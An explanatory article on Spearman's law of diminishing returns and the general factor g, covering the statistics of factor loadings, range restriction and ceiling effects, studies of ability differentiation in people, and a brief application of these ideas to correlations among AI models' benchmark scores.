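# Spearman's law of diminishing returns and the general capability factor in AI models

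## What a general factor is and what Spearman reported

Spearman's law of diminishing returns is the claim that people's scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among abler people than among less able people. The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed it in *The Abilities of Man* (1927), based mainly on a comparison between two groups of children. The law qualifies his earlier and far better established finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists summarize this tendency with a single dimension called the general factor, or g. The testable form of the law, called ability differentiation, is that the general factor accounts for a smaller fraction of the differences among abler people than among less able people.

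Researchers have since asked the same question about AI systems. Some people hope to make AI models strong in protective skills, such as defending computer networks, before the models become strong in dangerous ones. Critics often argue that a strong general factor makes this difficult, because abilities that rise together are hard to develop one at a time.

### From a table of scores to a general factor

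The analysis starts from a table with one row for each individual and one column for each test. The set of tests is called the battery. Here is an invented example with five pupils and three tests marked out of ten.

| Pupil | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Cara | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Dov | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Eve | 8 | 7 | 8 |

A correlation measures how closely two columns move together, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). For vocabulary and arithmetic, we take how far each pupil scored above or below the mean on each test (−2 and −1 for Ann), multiply the two numbers, and add up the products for all five pupils, which gives 8. We then divide by 10, a measure of how widely the scores in these two columns spread, to get a correlation of 0.8. The same steps give 0.7 for vocabulary and memory and 0.5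 for arithmetic and memory.

A correlation matrix is a grid of such figures, one for every pair of tests. Here every entry is positive. When all the tests in a battery correlate positively with one another across the people who took them, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. It appears so reliably in people that it has been called the "First Law of Intelligence", as Fogarty and Stankov (1995) mention in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*.

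To show how a general factor comes out of a correlation matrix, Spearman made up an idealized one, using five typical tests of his day.

| | Completion | Memory | Discrimination | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Completion | | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Memory | | | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Discrimination | | | | 0.09 |

Ten correlations look like ten separate facts, but five numbers reproduce them all. Assign 1.0 to Opposites, 0.8 to Completion, 0.6 to Memory and 0.3 to each of the last two, and every entry in the table is the product of two of those numbers: Completion and Memory, for instance, give 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The five numbers are the loadings. A test's loading expresses how strongly its score rises with the general factor. Spearman's own check for this pattern, the tetrad equation, needs no loadings at all. It takes four tests at a time and compares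 products of correlations, and here 0.80 × 0.09 equals 0.30 × 0.24, as it should. Where the equation holds throughout a table, he argued, every score splits into two independent parts:

score = (loading × g) + (weight × s)

Both g and the specific factor, s, differ from person to person, but a person's g is the same on every test, while their s varies from test to test. A test's specific variance is the variation in its scores that g doesn't explain, including measurement error unless the analyst removes that error first.

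Squaring a test's loading gives the fraction of its variance that the general factor accounts for, which is 64% for Completion and 9% for Cancellation. The general factor's share is the average of these fractions over the battery, about 44% in Spearman's imaginary table.

Many studies use principal components analysis instead of factor analysis. Principal components analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that has the largest possible variance, and mixes what the tests have in common with what is specific to each. Factor analysis assumes that each test has a specific part, and is meant to explain only the correlations between tests. The results can differ noticeably. In Spearman's table, the first principal component accounts for about 50% of the variance, while the factor accounts for 44%.

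In real test batteries, two similar tests often correlate more than their loadings on g would predict. By 1927 Spearman accepted that some tests share "group factors" in addition to g, and in one data set he found a very large one linking a test of reasoning to a test of generalization. A single general factor therefore usually summarizes a correlation matrix well but incompletely.

The general factor is also easy to mistake for a thing inside a person's head. Spearman himself warned against this, calling g "not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude". Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, makes the related point that a positive manifold is a property of the tests and the population together, since it takes both to produce a correlation. If we remove Dov and Eve from the table of five pupils, the correlation of vocabulary with arithmetic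 drops from 0.8 to 0.5, and memory now correlates at −0.5 with vocabulary and −1 with arithmetic. The positive manifold is gone, although the scores of Ann, Ben and Cara haven't changed. Cara's g therefore describes where she stands relative to some group on some battery, not how much of her mind consists of g.

The choice of battery matters just as much. Spearman complained that test makers of the 1920s tried out many tests and kept those that correlated best with all the others. A battery built this way will show a strong general factor partly because its makers dropped the tests that would have weakened that factor.

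### Why shares from different batteries do not compare

Even with honest selection, the share of a first principal component depends on how many tests the battery contains. Suppose there are K tests and every pair correlates at r. Put each test on a scale where its variance is 1, so that the total variance is K. With all correlations equal, the first principal component weights every test equally, and its variance works out at 1 + (K−1)r: the 1 comes from the tests' own variances and the rest from their correlations with the other K−1 tests. Dividing by the total gives

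share = (1 + (K−1)r) / K

With r = 0.5, the share is 62.5% for a battery of 4 tests and 53% for a battery of 15. The tests are equally correlated in both cases, but a reader who saw only the percentages would conclude that the general factor was weaker in the larger battery. The distortion is worst when correlations are low. Four uncorrelated tests still give a "first component" with 25% of the variance, because the variance is split equally among four components.

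Factor analysis avoids this problem. In the same idealised battery, every loading is the square root of r, so the share is r whether there are 4 tests or 15. A principal component's share can be converted to a mean correlation by multiplying it by K, subtracting 1, and dividing by K−1. Facon (2004), in *Are correlations between cognitive abilities highest in low-IQ groups during childhood?*, estimated average correlations from the size of the first component before comparing groups of children. The conversion corrects only for the number of tests. If one battery has three tests of verbal skill and another has one, their mean correlations will differ even if the same people take both.

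### What Spearman found in 1904 and 1927

Spearman (1904) introduced the general factor to psychology in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a preparatory school, he collected the boys' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, along with ratings of their musical talent, and tested how finely each boy could tell two tones apart. All the correlations were positive. Classics correlated at 0.66 with tone discrimination, which is surprisingly high for such different abilities, and even the lowest correlation, between musical talent and tone discrimination, was 0.40. The measure that correlated best with one of the others also tended to correlate best with the rest, a pattern Spearman later expressed in his tetrad equation.

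From this, Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", with something specific added in each. He put the ratio of general to specific influence at 15 to 1 for classics and 1 to 4 for music. He also wrote that the theory would need far more evidence before anyone accepted it even as a general principle, which was fair because it rested on small groups of children at a few schools.

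Spearman described the law of diminishing returns twenty-three years later, in a few pages of a chapter on what makes a test depend more or less on g. He proposed that one influence was the kind of person taking the test. His main evidence came from a researcher named Abelson, who had given the same twelve tests to 78 normal children and 22 children then called mentally "defective". The tests ranged from spotting absurdities and remembering sentences to tapping and strength of grip. The mean correlation between tests was 0.47 among the normal children and 0.78 in the low-ability group. By the formula above, a first principal component would account for at least 51% of the variance among the normal children and at least 80% in the low-ability group.

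For example, strength of grip correlated with spotting absurdities at 0.34 among the normal children and at 0.79 among the others. Even in the normal group, no correlation was negative. The law is that the positive manifold gets weaker as ability rises, but a general factor of some strength is present throughout.

Twenty-two children is a small group from which to estimate 66 correlations. Both means also use correlations corrected for attenuation, which raises each one to the value it would presumably have if the tests contained no measurement error. In the low-ability group, spotting absurdities correlates with five other tests at exactly 1.0 after correction. These values are hard to believe, and the correction probably overshot on a small sample. The comparison also covers only low and ordinary ability, with no gifted group.

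For the upper range of ability, Spearman had to rely on comparisons between age groups. Cyril Burt's reasoning test correlated with teachers' estimates at about 0.8 among children aged ten to twelve and at 0.59 among those aged thirteen to fourteen. A completion test correlated with g at 0.88 among schoolchildren and at 0.53 among university students, though these figures came from separate studies whose tests appeared to be similar. Spearman counted both declines as instances of his rule because the older groups had more of the ability that such tests measure. But age also brings other changes, and he conceded that growing up probably makes people differ more in their specific abilities, apart from any effect of the rule.

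Spearman also conceded that university students differ less from one another than schoolchildren do, because they have already passed an entrance requirement, and that "this in itself would tend to lower all correlations due to g". He had made the same argument in 1904, when low correlations among students at Columbia University seemed to count against his theory. He doubted whether such complications could account for the whole pattern, but said only that a genuine law was possible. Later writers have used the word "law" more confidently than he did.

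The law's name comes from Spearman's explanation. He pictured g as a supply of mental energy and the specific factors as engines that run on it. A ship making 15 knots on a moderate amount of coal can gain another five knots by burning more, but doubling the extra coal will not double the extra speed. Similarly, in economics, capital spent on a piece of land brings in a certain return and further spending brings in proportionately less, a principle that Facon traces to Turgot in the eighteenth century. If extra energy adds little to the performance of people who already have plenty, differences in energy among them will produce only small differences in their scores. Specific factors will then account for most of the differences, so scores on different tests will correlate less strongly in this group. The explanation is coherent, but the analogies are not evidence that minds work this way.

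After that, the law received little attention for about sixty years. Fogarty and Stankov credit its rediscovery to Detterman and Daniel, who in 1989 again reported higher correlations in low-ability groups. Most of the serious testing has been done since then.

### From people and tests to models and benchmarks

Hernández-Orallo applies the same arithmetic to AI agents, using agents instead of people as the rows of the table and tasks instead of tests as the columns. For present-day systems, the rows are models (trained AI systems such as the language models behind chatbots) and the columns are benchmarks (fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers). A positive manifold then means that models that score higher than other models on one benchmark tend to score higher on the other benchmarks too. Ability differentiation is the claim that this tendency is weaker among the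 more capable models.

He saw no reason to assume that the answer would match the human one. He raised the opposite possibility, that a positive manifold appears only once artificial agents reach some minimum level of intelligence and then grows stronger as AI progresses.

A psychologist can at least try to draw a representative sample of ten-year-olds, but nobody draws AI models at random. Developers build them, often as successive versions of one another, and an evaluator decides which to test. Testing very weak and very strong models together tends to raise the correlations between test scores, as including Dov and Eve with the other three did. A general factor among models therefore always describes the particular set of models someone chose to test.

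The general factor leaves out some of the information in the table. Correlations compare columns, whereas each row is one individual's profile of strengths and weaknesses. If every pupil in the invented class gained two points in vocabulary, every profile would change but every correlation would stay the same. Spearman moved quickly from correlations to profiles, arguing a page after the ship and the coal that since many abilities depend hardly at all on g, everyone must be "a genius at something". That claim about profiles needs separate evidence. Any claim about which profiles a developer could produce by training a model differently does too, because a table of existing models covers only what developers have chosen to build so far.

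## Four ways the general factor's share can fall

A model with only two tests shows what a lower correlation among abler people could mean for their profiles. Suppose both tests have the same loading, λ. Spearman's equation for a person's score, counted from the average, then becomes

score = λ × g + specific part

Let V be the variance of g in the group and θ the specific variance, which we take to be the same for both tests. The specific parts have no relation to g or to each other, so the two tests vary together only through g, and their covariance (the unstandardized form of a correlation) is λ²V. Each test's own variance is λ²V + θ. Dividing the first by the second gives

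correlation = λ²V / (λ²V + θ)

With equal loadings, this fraction is also the general factor's share. With λ = 0.8, V = 1 and θ = 0.36, each test has a variance of 1, and both the correlation and the share are 0.64.

We can measure how uneven the people in this group are by subtracting each person's score on one test from their score on the other. The g term is the same in both scores, so it cancels and leaves only the difference between the two specific parts. That difference has a variance of 2θ and a standard deviation of √(2θ), which here is 0.85. A larger standard deviation means larger gaps between people's two scores. The standard deviation doesn't depend on V or λ, so a change in either can alter the correlation considerably without changing the gaps.

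### Four changes that lower the correlation

First, the group can become more alike in g. If V drops from 1 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.192/0.552, or 0.35. This is range restriction, which Spearman conceded would lower the correlations among university students. The typical gap between a person's two scores is still 0.85.

Range restriction also affects studies that divide one sample in half. If g follows a bell curve and we cut the group at the median, each half keeps only about 36% of the original variance, and the correlation drops from 0.64 to 0.39 in both. The two halves can therefore be compared fairly with each other, but comparing the upper half with the whole group would seem to confirm Spearman's law whether or not it holds.

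If V returns to 1 and the specific variance doubles to 0.72, the correlation falls to 0.64/1.36, or 0.47, and the typical gap grows to 1.20. These people do have more uneven scores, but their abilities may not be more uneven, because θ includes measurement error, which could be the source of the extra variance. Tucker-Drob (2009) points out in *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* that a test is less accurate at levels of ability where it has few questions, and most tests have few very hard ones. Gaps caused by this inaccuracy would not reappear in the same places if the person took the tests again.

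The loadings themselves may also flatten as g rises, which is closest to what Spearman had in mind with his ship and its coal. We can write this by adding a squared term:

score = 0.8 × g − 0.1 × g² + specific part

The slope of this curve, 0.8 − 0.2g, is how much an extra unit of g adds to the score. It is 1.0 for someone one unit below the average and 0.6 for someone one unit above. If two groups are centred on those points, each with V = 1 and θ = 0.36, and we treat the curve as a straight line within each group, the correlation is 0.74 in the less able group and 0.50 in the more able one. If both tests flatten in the same way, g still cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so the typical gap is 0.85 in both groups.

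The last possibility is a ceiling effect. When a test is too easy for the strongest people in a group, extra ability can't raise their scores much, so their scores bunch near the top. If this shrank all differences in the same proportion, the correlation would stay at 0.64. But the few marks that strong people still lose may depend more on slips and odd gaps in knowledge than on g. Suppose the loading falls to 0.3 and the specific variance to 0.15. The correlation then falls to 0.09/0.24, or 0.375, and the typical gap shrinks to 0.55. AI benchmarks have the same problem when the best models get nearly everything right.

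Fogarty and Stankov think that ceiling effects explain much of the evidence for the law. They compare taking a test to lifting a weight. Extra energy helps a weak person a great deal in lifting a moderate weight, but hardly helps a strong person. If the weight is very heavy, the energy helps only the strong person, because the weak person still fails. If this is right, hard enough tests should reverse the law. To check, they gave 25 high-scoring and 20 low-scoring fifteen-year-old boys pairs of tasks to do at the same time, such as finding hidden figures while listening for a changed note. Performance on one pair correlated with performance on the other at 0.44 among the high scorers and at about zero among the low scorers.

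That is the reversal they predicted, but their explanation fits their own data poorly. It implies that the low scorers struggled so much that the tests could no longer rank them, yet those boys' scores were about as spread out and as reliable as the others'. A correlation near zero among twenty boys is also compatible with a true value of about 0.4. Their second study tests the idea better. It used speed tests that everyone finds easy and where most of the scores are times, so there was no obvious ceiling, and correlations were much the same in the abler and less able groups.

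### Why a lower share need not mean more uneven people

| | λ | V | θ | Correlation | Typical gap | Gap after rescaling each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Narrower group | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Larger specific variance | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Flatter loadings | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
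| Ceiling | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 1.12 |

The correlation falls in all four cases, but the gaps between a person's scores on different tests widen only when specific variance grows. Under a ceiling those gaps narrow, even though the general factor's share falls considerably. The share is general variance divided by total variance, so it can fall because general variance shrank or because total variance grew. We therefore can't tell from a lower share among abler people whether their scores are more uneven than other people's, less uneven or equally uneven.

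Conversely, the correlation can rise while the typical gap widens. If specific variance doubles and the variance of g triples, the correlation rises to 0.73 and the gap widens to 1.20. A strong general factor in a very mixed population can therefore coexist with large differences between one individual's skills.

The last column of the table shows how rescaling scores can obscure this. Researchers often rescale scores to have a standard deviation of 1. If they do so separately in each group, the typical gap becomes √(2 × (1 − correlation)), which rises whenever the correlation falls. The narrower group then looks the most uneven, at 1.14, although nobody's profile in it has changed. The only group whose members did become more uneven shows a smaller rise than the group at the ceiling. To compare the profiles of abler and less able people, we have to keep both groups' scores in the same units.

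### Comparing abler and less able groups

Most studies of Spearman's law divide people into a more able and a less able group and compare the correlations between tests in each group. Dividing people by their total score on the whole battery distorts these correlations, because among people with similar totals, anyone who does better on vocabulary must do worse on something else. A common remedy is to divide people by one test and leave that test out of the analysis.

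Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, describe a study of this kind with 10,535 Irish schoolchildren and eight tests. The researchers divided the children by verbal reasoning and analysed the other seven tests, then repeated this with other tests as the dividing test. Among the high scorers, the first principal component's share ranged from 36% to 46% depending on the dividing test. Some variation is expected because the remaining tests differ each time. But the dividing test may also share a group factor with some of the remaining tests, so that dividing by verbal reasoning, for instance, restricts the range of verbal skill more than that of spatial skill. The method assumes that this uneven restriction has little effect on the result, that the dividing test ranks people equally well at both ends, and that the two groups vary equally in g.

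Even when all of this holds, the comparison can go wrong. Sorjonen and Melin simulated 10,000 people whose true scores on fifteen tests rose with g in a straight line, which made Spearman's law false by construction. They then multiplied all of a person's scores by the same number between 0 and 1 to represent illness, low motivation or trouble with the language. When they divided these people into ten groups by their scores on a test left out of the analysis, the general factor was stronger in the lower groups. The pattern disappeared when they removed the disturbance. Someone who is ill does badly on every test, and the low-scoring groups contain people who were disturbed to very different degrees. This variation alone makes their scores rise and fall together.

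Unequal ranges are easier to deal with, at least in principle. We can rearrange the formula for the correlation, r, to get

r / (1 − r) = λ²V / θ

The left side is proportional to V. In the narrower group it is 0.53. Dividing by 0.3, the group's variance in g relative to the original, gives 1.78, which converts back to a correlation of 0.64. The correction works perfectly here because we know V and know that the loading and the specific variance stayed the same, but a researcher knows neither. According to Tucker-Drob, Deary and colleagues introduced an alternative in 1996, picking more and less able subsamples whose scores have similar distributions. This avoids the formula, but similar distributions of scores mean similar distributions of g only if a point on the test represents the same amount of ability at both ends of the scale.

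Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearmanʹs law of diminishing returns*, found that both the law and its reverse are easy to mimic, and noted that the vast majority of the evidence for the law comes from the traditional methods. Tucker-Drob has a more basic objection to dividing people into groups. The law describes a curve, in which g matters less and less as it rises. Fitting one straight line to the upper group and another to the lower only approximates that curve, with a break wherever the researcher split the groups. The researcher also has to divide people by an observed score, although the law is about g, which is unobserved.

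### Letting the loadings change with ability

Tucker-Drob's solution is to keep everyone in one analysis and fit the curve itself. Leaving out the terms for age, his model of each ability is

score = average + λ₁ × g + λ₂ × g² + specific part

A negative λ₂ means that the loading shrinks as g rises, as in the example with −0.1. He estimated λ₂ for seven broad abilities, such as processing speed and short-term memory, in 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101. The full model also lets average scores rise and fall with age and lets the loadings change with age. Older children are abler than younger ones, so an effect of growing up could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of ability.

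The model's squared term is convenient but cannot be right everywhere. With the figures above, the curve peaks at g = 4, and beyond that point more g would lower the score. The model also treats the specific variance as the same at every level of g. If abler people differed from the rest only in having larger specific variance, λ₂ should come out near zero, and this analysis would miss the one change that makes profiles more uneven. A test ceiling bends the curve just as flattening loadings do, so Tucker-Drob checked whether scores piled up at the top of any scale and found no sign of it. He also repeated the analysis on people within one standard deviation of the average, where the tests have plenty of questions, and got similar results.

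When a test's g loading changes with the level of g, a manual can't list a single loading for the test. Reynolds (2013), in *Interpreting the g Loadings of Intelligence Test Composite Scores*, concludes that psychologists need to know a child's general level before they can tell how much g contributed to the child's score.

Other models relax the assumption about specific variance. *Modeling differentiation of cognitive abilities within the higher-order factor model*, a 2010 paper by Molenaar, Dolan, Wicherts and van der Maas, argues that correlations could differ in five ways, only one of which is a change in the role of g. *Modeling ability differentiation in the second-order factor model* (2011), by three of the same researchers, proposes a model with separate terms for three of these possibilities. The loadings can flatten, the specific variance can change with g, and g can have a skewed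 distribution, with a long tail of low values and a cluster of high ones. This skew is a form of range restriction, because people in the upper half differ less in g than people in the lower half.

Models of this kind are called moderated factor analysis because they let the loading or the specific variance depend on another variable, the moderator. The researcher usually has to choose the form of that dependence, such as a straight line, in advance. Separating the terms also takes a lot of data. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, cite a calculation that nonlinear factor analysis needs at least 1,450 people for a good chance of detecting ability differentiation, compared with 250 for detecting a change with age.

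The researchers used data on 17,979 American children, who were tested up to seven times between the start of kindergarten and fifth grade. Because the same child took a mathematics test in several years, they could separate a lasting specific ability in mathematics from the errors of any one occasion, which a single round of tests doesn't allow. Their model has a g² term for diminishing returns and a term that multiplies g by the specific ability. A positive coefficient on the second term means that specific strengths and weaknesses count for more among abler children, and a negative one means that they count for less. This addresses the question about profiles much more directly than a comparison of shares does.

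Another method, local structural equation modelling, drops the requirement to choose a shape. Robitzsch (2023), in *Estimating Local Structural Equation Models*, explains how it works. The researcher picks a series of points along the moderator, say IQs of 80, 90, 100 and so on from a separate test, and fits an ordinary factor model at each one. Everybody can contribute to every fit, but with a weight that depends on how far they are from the point:

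weight = exp(−x²/2), where x = distance / bandwidth

The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall off. It is usually set to 1.1 × N^(−1/5) × the moderator's standard deviation, which is about 4 IQ points for 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 15. Someone five points from the chosen IQ then gets a weight of about a half, and someone ten points away about a twentieth. Plotting the loading at each point shows how it changes, whatever the shape. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling nonlinear moderation effects with local structural equation modelling (LSEM)*, recommend the method because a model that allows only straight-line change can miss other kinds.

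The method suits moderators such as age, which we can observe directly and which the factor model does not estimate. Ability is harder to use as a moderator because the researcher needs a separate measure of it, and if that measure is very good, people near any chosen point on it will barely differ in g. In Sorjonen and Melin's simulated groups, the more closely the left-out test tracked g, the less variance the first component explained in every group. Range restriction can therefore still affect a smooth curve of loadings, and comparing two points on the curve assumes that the restriction is equally severe at both.

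### Why the unit of g matters

All these methods are limited because g has no natural unit. In the formula for the correlation, λ and V appear only in the product λ²V, so the data cannot determine each separately. Analysts usually set V to 1. For the narrower group, where V was really 0.3, this changes the loading from 0.8 to 0.8 × √0.3, or 0.44, so the group's narrower range looks like a weaker influence of g. Tucker-Drob analysed schoolchildren, students and other adults separately, with V set to 1 in each group, and warned against comparing the three sets of loadings because the adults probably varied more.

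The same ambiguity can arise within a single group. If every test in the battery bends in the same proportion as the curve 0.8g − 0.1g², ability can be measured on a new scale, h = g − 0.125g². Each score is then a straight-line function of h (0.8 × h for the curve above) plus a specific part, and the diminishing returns disappear. The new scale changes the spacing of people. Someone at 1 and someone at 2 on the old scale were as far apart as someone at −2 and someone at −1, but on the new scale the abler pair are 0.63 apart and the less able pair 1.38.

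So "g matters less among abler people" and "abler people differ less in g" can describe the same scores. An analyst who assumes that g follows a bell curve will report the first, and one who assumes that test scores rise in a straight line with g will report the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second should count as differentiation. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* treats a systematic change in a factor's variance as one form of it, while critics of the early studies treated unequal ranges as an artefact to remove. The data can help decide between the two descriptions only if the relation between g and scores curves more for some tests than for others, or if something outside the analysis fixes the unit in which g is measured.

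Test scores raise the same problem. Tucker-Drob used scores based on the Rasch model, in which the chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. On his scale, the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 75% when ability is ten points higher, 90% at twenty points higher and 96% at thirty. If every question on a test has a difficulty of 500, raising ability from 500 to 530 in three equal steps raises the expected score by 25, 15 and then 6 percentage points. If every question has a difficulty of 530, the same steps add 6, 15 and then 25. Counting correct answers therefore produces diminishing returns on the easy test and increasing returns on the hard one, even for people with the same abilities. In Tucker-Drob's simulations, adding easy or difficult questions to a balanced test caused this distortion,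 and using Rasch scores largely removed it.

In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (SLODR is short for Spearman's law), Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) tested whether moderated factor analysis could distinguish a real effect from such distortions. They simulated three data sets. The law was true in the first. In the second it was false, but the scale was stretched at the low end and squeezed at the high end, as happens when a test has too many easy questions. In the third it was also false, but the sample left out the highest scorers. The loadings appeared to fall with ability in all three, most steeply in the third. The specific variance in the third also appeared to fall, which might have exposed the artefact, since the law predicts a rise. But when the researchers reshaped that data set's scores into a bell curve, a routine step in test construction, the specific variance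 appeared to rise, and the results closely resembled those from the data set where the law was true.

They doubt that conventional test scores can separate the two situations even in principle. Scores based on the difficulty of each question, like Tucker-Drob's, might do so. Korneev and colleagues calculated such scores for 11,171 recruits to military schools. The loadings tended to fall as ability rose, but the specific variance on most of the tests fell too, which matches neither Spearman's law nor a simple absence of it. Some recruits had also guessed on the multiple-choice questions, and the scoring model did not allow for guessing.

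## The evidence in people

Much of the modern evidence comes from the standardisation samples for intelligence tests. A standardisation sample is a large group, resembling the whole population, that takes a test before its release so that psychologists can later compare anyone's score with the population's. In 1989 Detterman and Daniel divided the samples for the American children's and adults' versions of the Wechsler tests into five ability groups each. The lowest group had IQs below 78 and the highest above 122. Fogarty and Stankov quote the average correlations between tests that Detterman and Daniel found when they formed the groups by scores on Information, a test of general knowledge.

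| Sample | Lowest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Adults | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

These figures are not corrected for measurement error. Tucker-Drob reports a fall from about 0.7 to about 0.4 in the same samples, presumably with the correction. The fall is in the same direction as the one Spearman saw in 1927, and this time the data include people of high ability. But nearly two thirds of it happens between the lowest group and the next one up, and the correlations in the highest group are no lower than in the group just below it.

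Correlations could be higher in the lowest group because it varies more in g. But its cut-off is as far below the average as the highest group's is above it, so the two groups should have about the same range if ability follows a bell curve. If only the variance of g differed, the values of r / (1 − r) from the previous section imply that it would have to be 3.6 times as large in the lowest adult group as in the highest. That is a large difference to attribute to chance or a badly spaced scale. For the second-lowest group the figure is only 1.7, which either could explain much more easily.

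Detterman and Daniel found the same pattern when they compared people with intellectual disabilities to college students. Facon also mentions two studies of his own in which the pattern continued within the range of intellectual disability. Researchers have repeatedly found a large effect at the bottom of the scale, and most of the dispute is about people above that range.

### How much the share differs between groups

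In 1996 Deary and colleagues applied their method of comparing similarly distributed subsamples to the Irish schoolchildren described in the previous section, aged 14 to 17. The first principal component's share of the variance was only about two percentage points higher in the less able groups. That difference is small compared with the ten-point change in the share among high scorers when researchers used a different test to divide the sample.

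Abad and colleagues (2003) used the same method on Spanish university applicants and on a Spanish standardisation sample, and Kane, Oakland and Brand (2006) used it on an American one. Reynolds and Keith (2007) fitted a factor model to each group instead. The table gives their results as Tucker-Drob summarises them.

| Researchers | People | How much higher the general factor's share was in the less able group |
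|---|---|---|
| Deary and colleagues | 10,500 schoolchildren, ages 14–17 | about 2 points |
| Abad and colleagues | 3,430 university applicants | about 2 points |
| Abad and colleagues | 823 adults, ages 20–54 | about 12 points |
| Reynolds and Keith | 2,375 young people, ages 6–18 | about 10 points |
| Kane, Oakland and Brand | 6,359 people, ages 2–95 | 23 points (52% against 29%) |

All five differences are in the direction Spearman predicted, but their sizes vary widely. Abad's team found differences of both 2 and 12 points using the same method, so method alone can't explain the variation. University applicants include few people of low ability, so they should show little of the effect if it is concentrated at the low end of the range. That doesn't explain why the Irish schoolchildren showed so little of it.

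Jensen (2003) used a simpler division. He took the American standardisation samples of the same two Wechsler tests that Detterman and Daniel had used, sorted people into five age groups and split each group at an IQ of 100. According to Facon, the average correlation among children aged 6 to 11 was 0.21 in the lower half and 0.15 in the upper half. Among adults aged 25 to 54, it was 0.43 in the lower half and 0.18 in the upper half. All of these correlations are artificially low because Jensen divided people by their total score, but that should affect both halves about equally. The result doesn't rule out that the law depends on people of very low ability, because on a bell curve about one in seven people in the lower half has an IQ below 78.

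Another way to get two ability groups, without dividing people by test score, is to use populations whose average scores already differ. *Spearman's "Law of Diminishing Returns" in samples of Dutch and immigrant children* (te Nijenhuis and Hartmann, 2006) compared people of Dutch origin with immigrants to the Netherlands in five samples. The immigrants' average scores were 1 to 1.5 standard deviations lower, but the groups had very similar variances and reliabilities. The effects ranged from −0.012 to 0.097, with an average of 0.02 in the direction of the law.

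Te Nijenhuis and Hartmann regard this as consistent with more than 75 years of research that establishes the law as real. It is consistent, but an average of 0.02 is close to zero, and even that may be too high. If some of the immigrants knew Dutch much better than others, differences in fluency would have raised or lowered each person's scores together. In Sorjonen and Melin's simulation, this kind of disturbance produced a false appearance of the law.

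### Curves fitted to the whole range of ability

Comparisons of groups do not show whether the role of g declines steadily or drops only near the bottom. Tucker-Drob fitted curves that help answer this question, using the standardisation sample of the Woodcock-Johnson III, an American test battery. He analysed 4,057 schoolchildren, 779 students and 1,437 other adults separately. The squared term was negative for all seven abilities in all three groups, so all 21 loadings appeared to shrink as g rose. Eleven of the 21 estimates were statistically significant at his strict 1% level.

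He estimates that the general factor's share of the variance falls by 20 to 45 percentage points from the 7th to the 93rd percentile of g. This is far more than the two points in the Irish data, partly because he compares two distant points on a curve, whereas comparing two groups averages over everyone in them. He also found similar results among people within one standard deviation of the average, which is further evidence against the idea that the law depends on a few very low scorers.

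The law held more strongly for some abilities than for others. We can calculate from his coefficients that among schoolchildren, an extra standard deviation of g goes with about 14 more points of verbal knowledge on his Rasch scale at the 7th percentile, but only about 7.5 more at the 93rd. For visual–spatial thinking the gains are 4.2 and 3.8 points, so the relationship is almost linear.

The same calculation for knowledge among adults gives 49 points at the 7th percentile and 2 points at the 93rd. The fitted curve peaks at about the 95th percentile, and beyond that it implies that abler adults know less, which shows the weakness of the squared term in real data. The data may well contain a real bend, but the shape of the equation probably accounts for part of a drop as large as 45 points.

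The unevenness does help with one problem from the previous section, because rescaling g can remove the diminishing returns completely only if the curves for all the tests bend by the same amount relative to their slopes. Among the adults in Tucker-Drob's study, the curve for knowledge bends about six times as sharply, relative to its slope, as the curve for storing and retrieving memories. Rescaling g could remove any bending the tests have in common, but it could not straighten both curves.

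Der and Deary (2003) addressed the question of units in another way, by relating scores on a reasoning test to reaction times, which have a natural unit in seconds. For simple reaction time, where a person just responds to a signal, a curve fitted better than a straight line and bent in the direction that the law predicts. For reaction times that also required a choice, a straight line was adequate. Because time has a natural unit, Facon suggests basing future tests of the law on timed tasks. In Der and Deary's data, though, the reasoning scores had no natural unit, so their scale could still have been stretched at one end.

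Reynolds looked for nonlinear loadings in the composite scores of the Differential Ability Scales, each of which combines several related tests. His advice to psychologists makes sense only if the loadings change appreciably within the range of ability they see in practice.

Later studies of young people produced more mixed results. *General Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Adolescence* (Breit, Brunner and Preckel, 2020) fitted nonlinear factor models to two large samples. In the first, a nationally representative sample of 7,127 American students, the general factor weakened as ability rose, more so among older adolescents. The second sample provided little evidence of this weakening, although most of the findings about age held up. This inconsistency counts against calling the pattern a law, since the same team ran similar analyses on both samples. *Age and ability differentiation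 in children* (Breit, Brunner and Preckel, 2021) reviewed the research on children and concluded that it still needed studies that used suitable methods to examine the effects of age and ability together.

The most recent results are more favourable to the law. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (Breit, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) combined nonlinear factor analyses of German standardisation samples for the Wechsler tests, covering 4,129 people. It found ability differentiation at every age, with particularly large effects among young adults.

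### A century of studies combined

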